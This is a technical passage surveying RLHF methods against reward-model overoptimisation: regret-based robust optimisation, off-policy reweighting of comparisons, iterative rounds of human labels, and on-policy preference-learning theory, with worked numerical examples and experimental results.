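Optimising a policy for the worst-case reward can make it too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Suppose the absolute errors in the scores of all responses to a prompt sum to at most δ.

For a policy's value, the worst error subtracts δ from its most probable response. Maximising the worst-case value therefore means maximising the average score minus δ times the highest probability, which spreads the policy out even over low-scoring responses. For regret, the worst error adds δ to a single response that the policy should have given more often. The worst-case regret is

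δ + max over y of [ r̂(y) − δ π(y) ] − the average score under π.

The maximum falls on a response that scores well but the policy rarely gives. With scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 and δ = 2, minimising this regret gives the three responses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, while maximising the worst-case value gives each a probability of one third. With δ = 1, minimising the regret gives the first two responses 60% and 40%, and the last one 0%.

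The paper proves that the regret method achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value method whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly, but overoptimisation is most harmful when the ranking is wrong. If the top-scoring response has a true reward of −1, an error that δ = 2 allows, the regret policy has an average true reward of −0.16, compared with 0 for the uniform policy.

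A language model has too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical algorithm estimates the result from the groups of responses that GRPO already samples. The algorithm adds a bonus to responses that score well but have a low probability. The budget δ increases with the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, since the reward model is probably less accurate further from that model. The budget does not depend on which responses people compared, so at a given divergence it allows for the same total error whether or not the high-scoring responses resemble the compared ones.

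In the experiments, the policy had half a billion parameters, and a larger reward model served as the gold standard. The regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one response, reached 1.17, slightly below PPO's 1.20. The regret method also needs a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings, so it does not fully solve the problem for developers who have only one reward model and no better way to judge responses.

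Ensembles did poorly in the same experiments. Averaging the reward models gave a peak of 0.94, and subtracting their disagreement gave 1.00, both below PPO with a single model. This conflicts with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used different models and tasks and varied the pretraining. Developers can't assume an ensemble will help without testing it on their own task.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

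Cautious methods either keep the reward model's fit to the old data or make it more conservative. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that the fit should change as the policy changes.

Their argument applies when the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. The best approximation then depends on the responses for which the reward is being approximated. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model fitted on the starting policy's responses converges to the best approximation for those responses. A later policy produces different responses, for which another approximation usually has a lower loss. The original fit is then a statistically inconsistent estimate of the best reward model for the later policy.

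For example, suppose summaries have length 1, 2 or 3, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model can only multiply length by a number θ. The starting policy writes short, medium and long summaries 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. With unlimited comparisons of its summaries, the best-fitting θ is about 0.56, because most comparisons are between short and medium ones, so the long summary gets the highest score. Optimising the policy exactly against this reward model with β = 0.1 then makes it write long summaries 97% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.03.

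If the policy instead wrote short, medium and long summaries 5%, 45% and 50% of the time, the best θ would be −0.56. If developers refit the reward model to the current policy's distribution after every small training step, training stops when short and long summaries are equally common. At that point the policy writes medium summaries 59% of the time, which is the best result that training on a score proportional to length can reach.

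A reward model that could represent the peak at medium length would converge to the same answer under either distribution, because both include all three lengths. The inconsistency therefore comes from distribution shift and misspecification together. With a limited number of comparisons, shift can cause errors even without misspecification.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Developers can imitate a fit to the current policy π without new labels by multiplying the loss for each old comparison by

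w = [ π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π_ref(y⁺ | x) π_ref(y⁻ | x) ],

where π_ref is the starting policy that wrote both responses. In the example with three lengths, the density ratios for moving from the starting proportions to 5%, 45% and 50% are 0.1, 1 and 10. A comparison between a medium and a long summary then has a weight of 10, and one between a short and a medium summary has a weight of 0.1.

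If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C_l, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on the current policy's responses is within

4W × (complexity of the reward class) + W C_l √( 2 log(2/δ) / n )

of the lowest loss the class can achieve there. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and the complexity term measures how well the reward class can fit random labels to n comparisons. Both terms usually shrink as 1/√n, so keeping the bound the same when W rises from 1 to 100 takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. W can be as large as the square of the largest density ratio, because each comparison contains two responses. For long texts these weights quickly become unusable, as they do in evaluation.

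The bound also covers only the reward model's loss. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent reward model does not guarantee that the policy converges to the best one.

Refitting after every update would be too expensive, so they work in stages:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, using the current reward model.
2. Refit the reward model to the original comparisons, with weights for the new policy.
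3. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value model and optimiser, and continue training.

In their experiments, an existing reward model supplied the labels and also evaluated the final policies. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
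| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but much of the improvement probably doesn't come from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues reduced the variance of the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They therefore refitted the reward model with nearly equal weight on every comparison.

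Their own ablation also supports training in stages with a moving reference more strongly than it supports reweighting. In a single run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The standard deviation across three seeds in the main experiment was about 2 to 3 points, so the gap between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance.

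As with reweighted win rates, developers also need the starting policy's probability for every response, which often rules out public datasets.

### Repeated rounds of human labels

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses avoids the need for density ratios. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this in repeated rounds at Anthropic. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the earlier data, then fitted new reward models and trained new policies.

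According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and Meta's Llama 2 project typically ran such rounds weekly. Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

Bai and colleagues hoped that training the reward model on better responses would help it make finer distinctions. Its accuracy was 74% on responses from the early models, 70% on the best of several samples, and 67% on responses from the repeatedly trained policies. They attribute the decline to good responses being hard to compare with one another. Training also made the policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

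To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, using reward models trained on equal numbers of comparisons. One reward model used about 44,000 comparisons from the early models, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. All other training settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons improve the policy, although the experiment covered only helpfulness. The reward models' predictions still didn't match the crowdworkers' ratings of the repeatedly trained policies.

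Human labels are the main cost. At the $2 to $5 per comparison that the practitioners' handbook gives, 15,000 comparisons cost $30,000 to $75,000.

### How each round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting preferences in rounds can require far fewer comparisons than collecting one large dataset from the starting policy. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an oracle labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new pairs. The KL reference stays fixed at the starting policy.

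The policies have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( θ · φ(x, y) ),

with fixed features φ and weights θ no longer than R. The target is the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, and r is the distance between the current weights and the target's. The coverage factor C(r) compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under policies within distance r of it, in the worst case. C(r) is 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). After a round of n comparisons, the squared error is at most about C(r) times a constant divided by n. A policy closer to the target therefore collects more useful comparisons, which bring the next policy closer still.

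Suppose the starting distance is 3, the coverage factor is e^(2r), and a round is large enough to make the new squared distance 0.01 times the coverage factor.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If all the comparisons came from the starting policy, the coverage factor would remain 403. Five rounds' worth of comparisons would then lower the bound only to 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 315 rounds' worth. Each round also has to be large enough. With a third as many comparisons per round, the bound after the first round would be 3.5, which is larger than the starting distance, so the guarantee would never take effect.

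Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. Their hard cases have a target policy that gives all responses similar probabilities and a starting policy that almost never writes some of them. To bring the weights within ε of the target, any method that uses only the starting policy's responses needs on the order of

C(R)/ε²

comparisons. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, repeated rounds need the larger of

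R²/ε² and C(R) × log(R/ε).

The coverage factor is therefore multiplied by log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, these are 4.6 and 10,000. The total still includes a 1/ε² term, but that term does not contain the coverage factor. If R = 10 and C(R) = 22,000, offline learning requires 220 million comparisons, while repeated rounds require about one million. The logarithmic term is the larger of the two only when coverage is poor enough.

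These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the target policy belongs to the linear class.
- The features vary in every direction under the target policy, and the coverage factor grows regularly with distance.
- Each round has enough comparisons to overcome the starting policy's poor coverage.
- The oracle is exact, which means that its choices follow the true preference probabilities.

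The required round sizes are also far too large to be a practical guide. With 4,096 features, the theorem's explicit constants give nearly 50 billion comparisons per round, even if the coverage factor is 1. The theory is more useful for deciding how to divide a labelling budget between rounds. Kim and colleagues find that when coverage improves quickly, the first and last rounds should be the largest, because the first has poor coverage and the last determines the final precision.

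### Getting there in two rounds

A well-chosen set of extra responses can remove the dependence on coverage. Kim and colleagues draw half the comparisons in each round from the current policy and half from a fixed design calculated before training. To calculate the design, they first find, for each prompt, a distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response's reward relative to the average. They then choose how often to use each prompt. This method extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem described earlier to comparisons across many prompts.

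The designed half makes the first fitted policy reasonably accurate for all responses, including those that the starting policy rarely writes. In the second round, the fitted policy's responses then give precision close to the target. Two rounds are enough, each with on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. This method no longer requires the target policy to vary the features in every direction, but the theorem requires ε to be at most about 1/d.

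The calculation covers every prompt and every possible response. Developers could approximate it with a pool of candidate responses, but the guarantee would then apply only to that pool. Kim and colleagues did not include this design in their language-model experiments.

### Experiments with fresh comparisons

Their experiments tested ordinary repeated rounds, with reward models as labelers. On Reddit summaries, DPO with new responses in each of five rounds kept improving, while DPO with five passes through the first round's data soon stalled and then got worse. In general chat, three rounds raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes through fixed data.

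The repeated rounds had three to five times as many labelled pairs, so these results do not show how much of the benefit came from on-policy responses and how much from more labels. After one round, on-policy DPO scored 39.8% in general chat, lower than the fixed-data version scored after three passes. The equal-size comparison by Bai and colleagues is better evidence on this point.

Kim and colleagues also studied reward distillation, in which the policy learns from differences between a reward model's scores instead of from the model's choices between responses. Scores don't have the randomness of choices, so the error can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. But more rounds can't reduce the error below a limit set by the reward model's own error.

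### Errors that new labels preserve

The same limit applies to human labelers. If the oracle's preferences differ from the true ones, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences.

Suppose that soothing phrases make a summary 1 point worse, but labelers find them reassuring and rate the summary 0.5 points better. A reward model fitted to only a few such summaries might overestimate this effect and add 3 points. New comparisons from the same labelers would lower the estimate to 0.5, but not to the correct value of −1. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds that a summary contains these phrases by e⁵, or about 148. If the starting policy uses them in one summary in a thousand, the trained policy uses them in about 13% of summaries, whereas correct labels would have made them almost disappear.

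More rounds can even make such an error harder to notice, because the reward model's predictions increasingly match the labelers' choices. To correct it, developers have to improve the labelers' judgements, for example by giving labelers the same extra time and source material as the evaluators in the previous section. Each label then costs more, and the older labels still contain the error.
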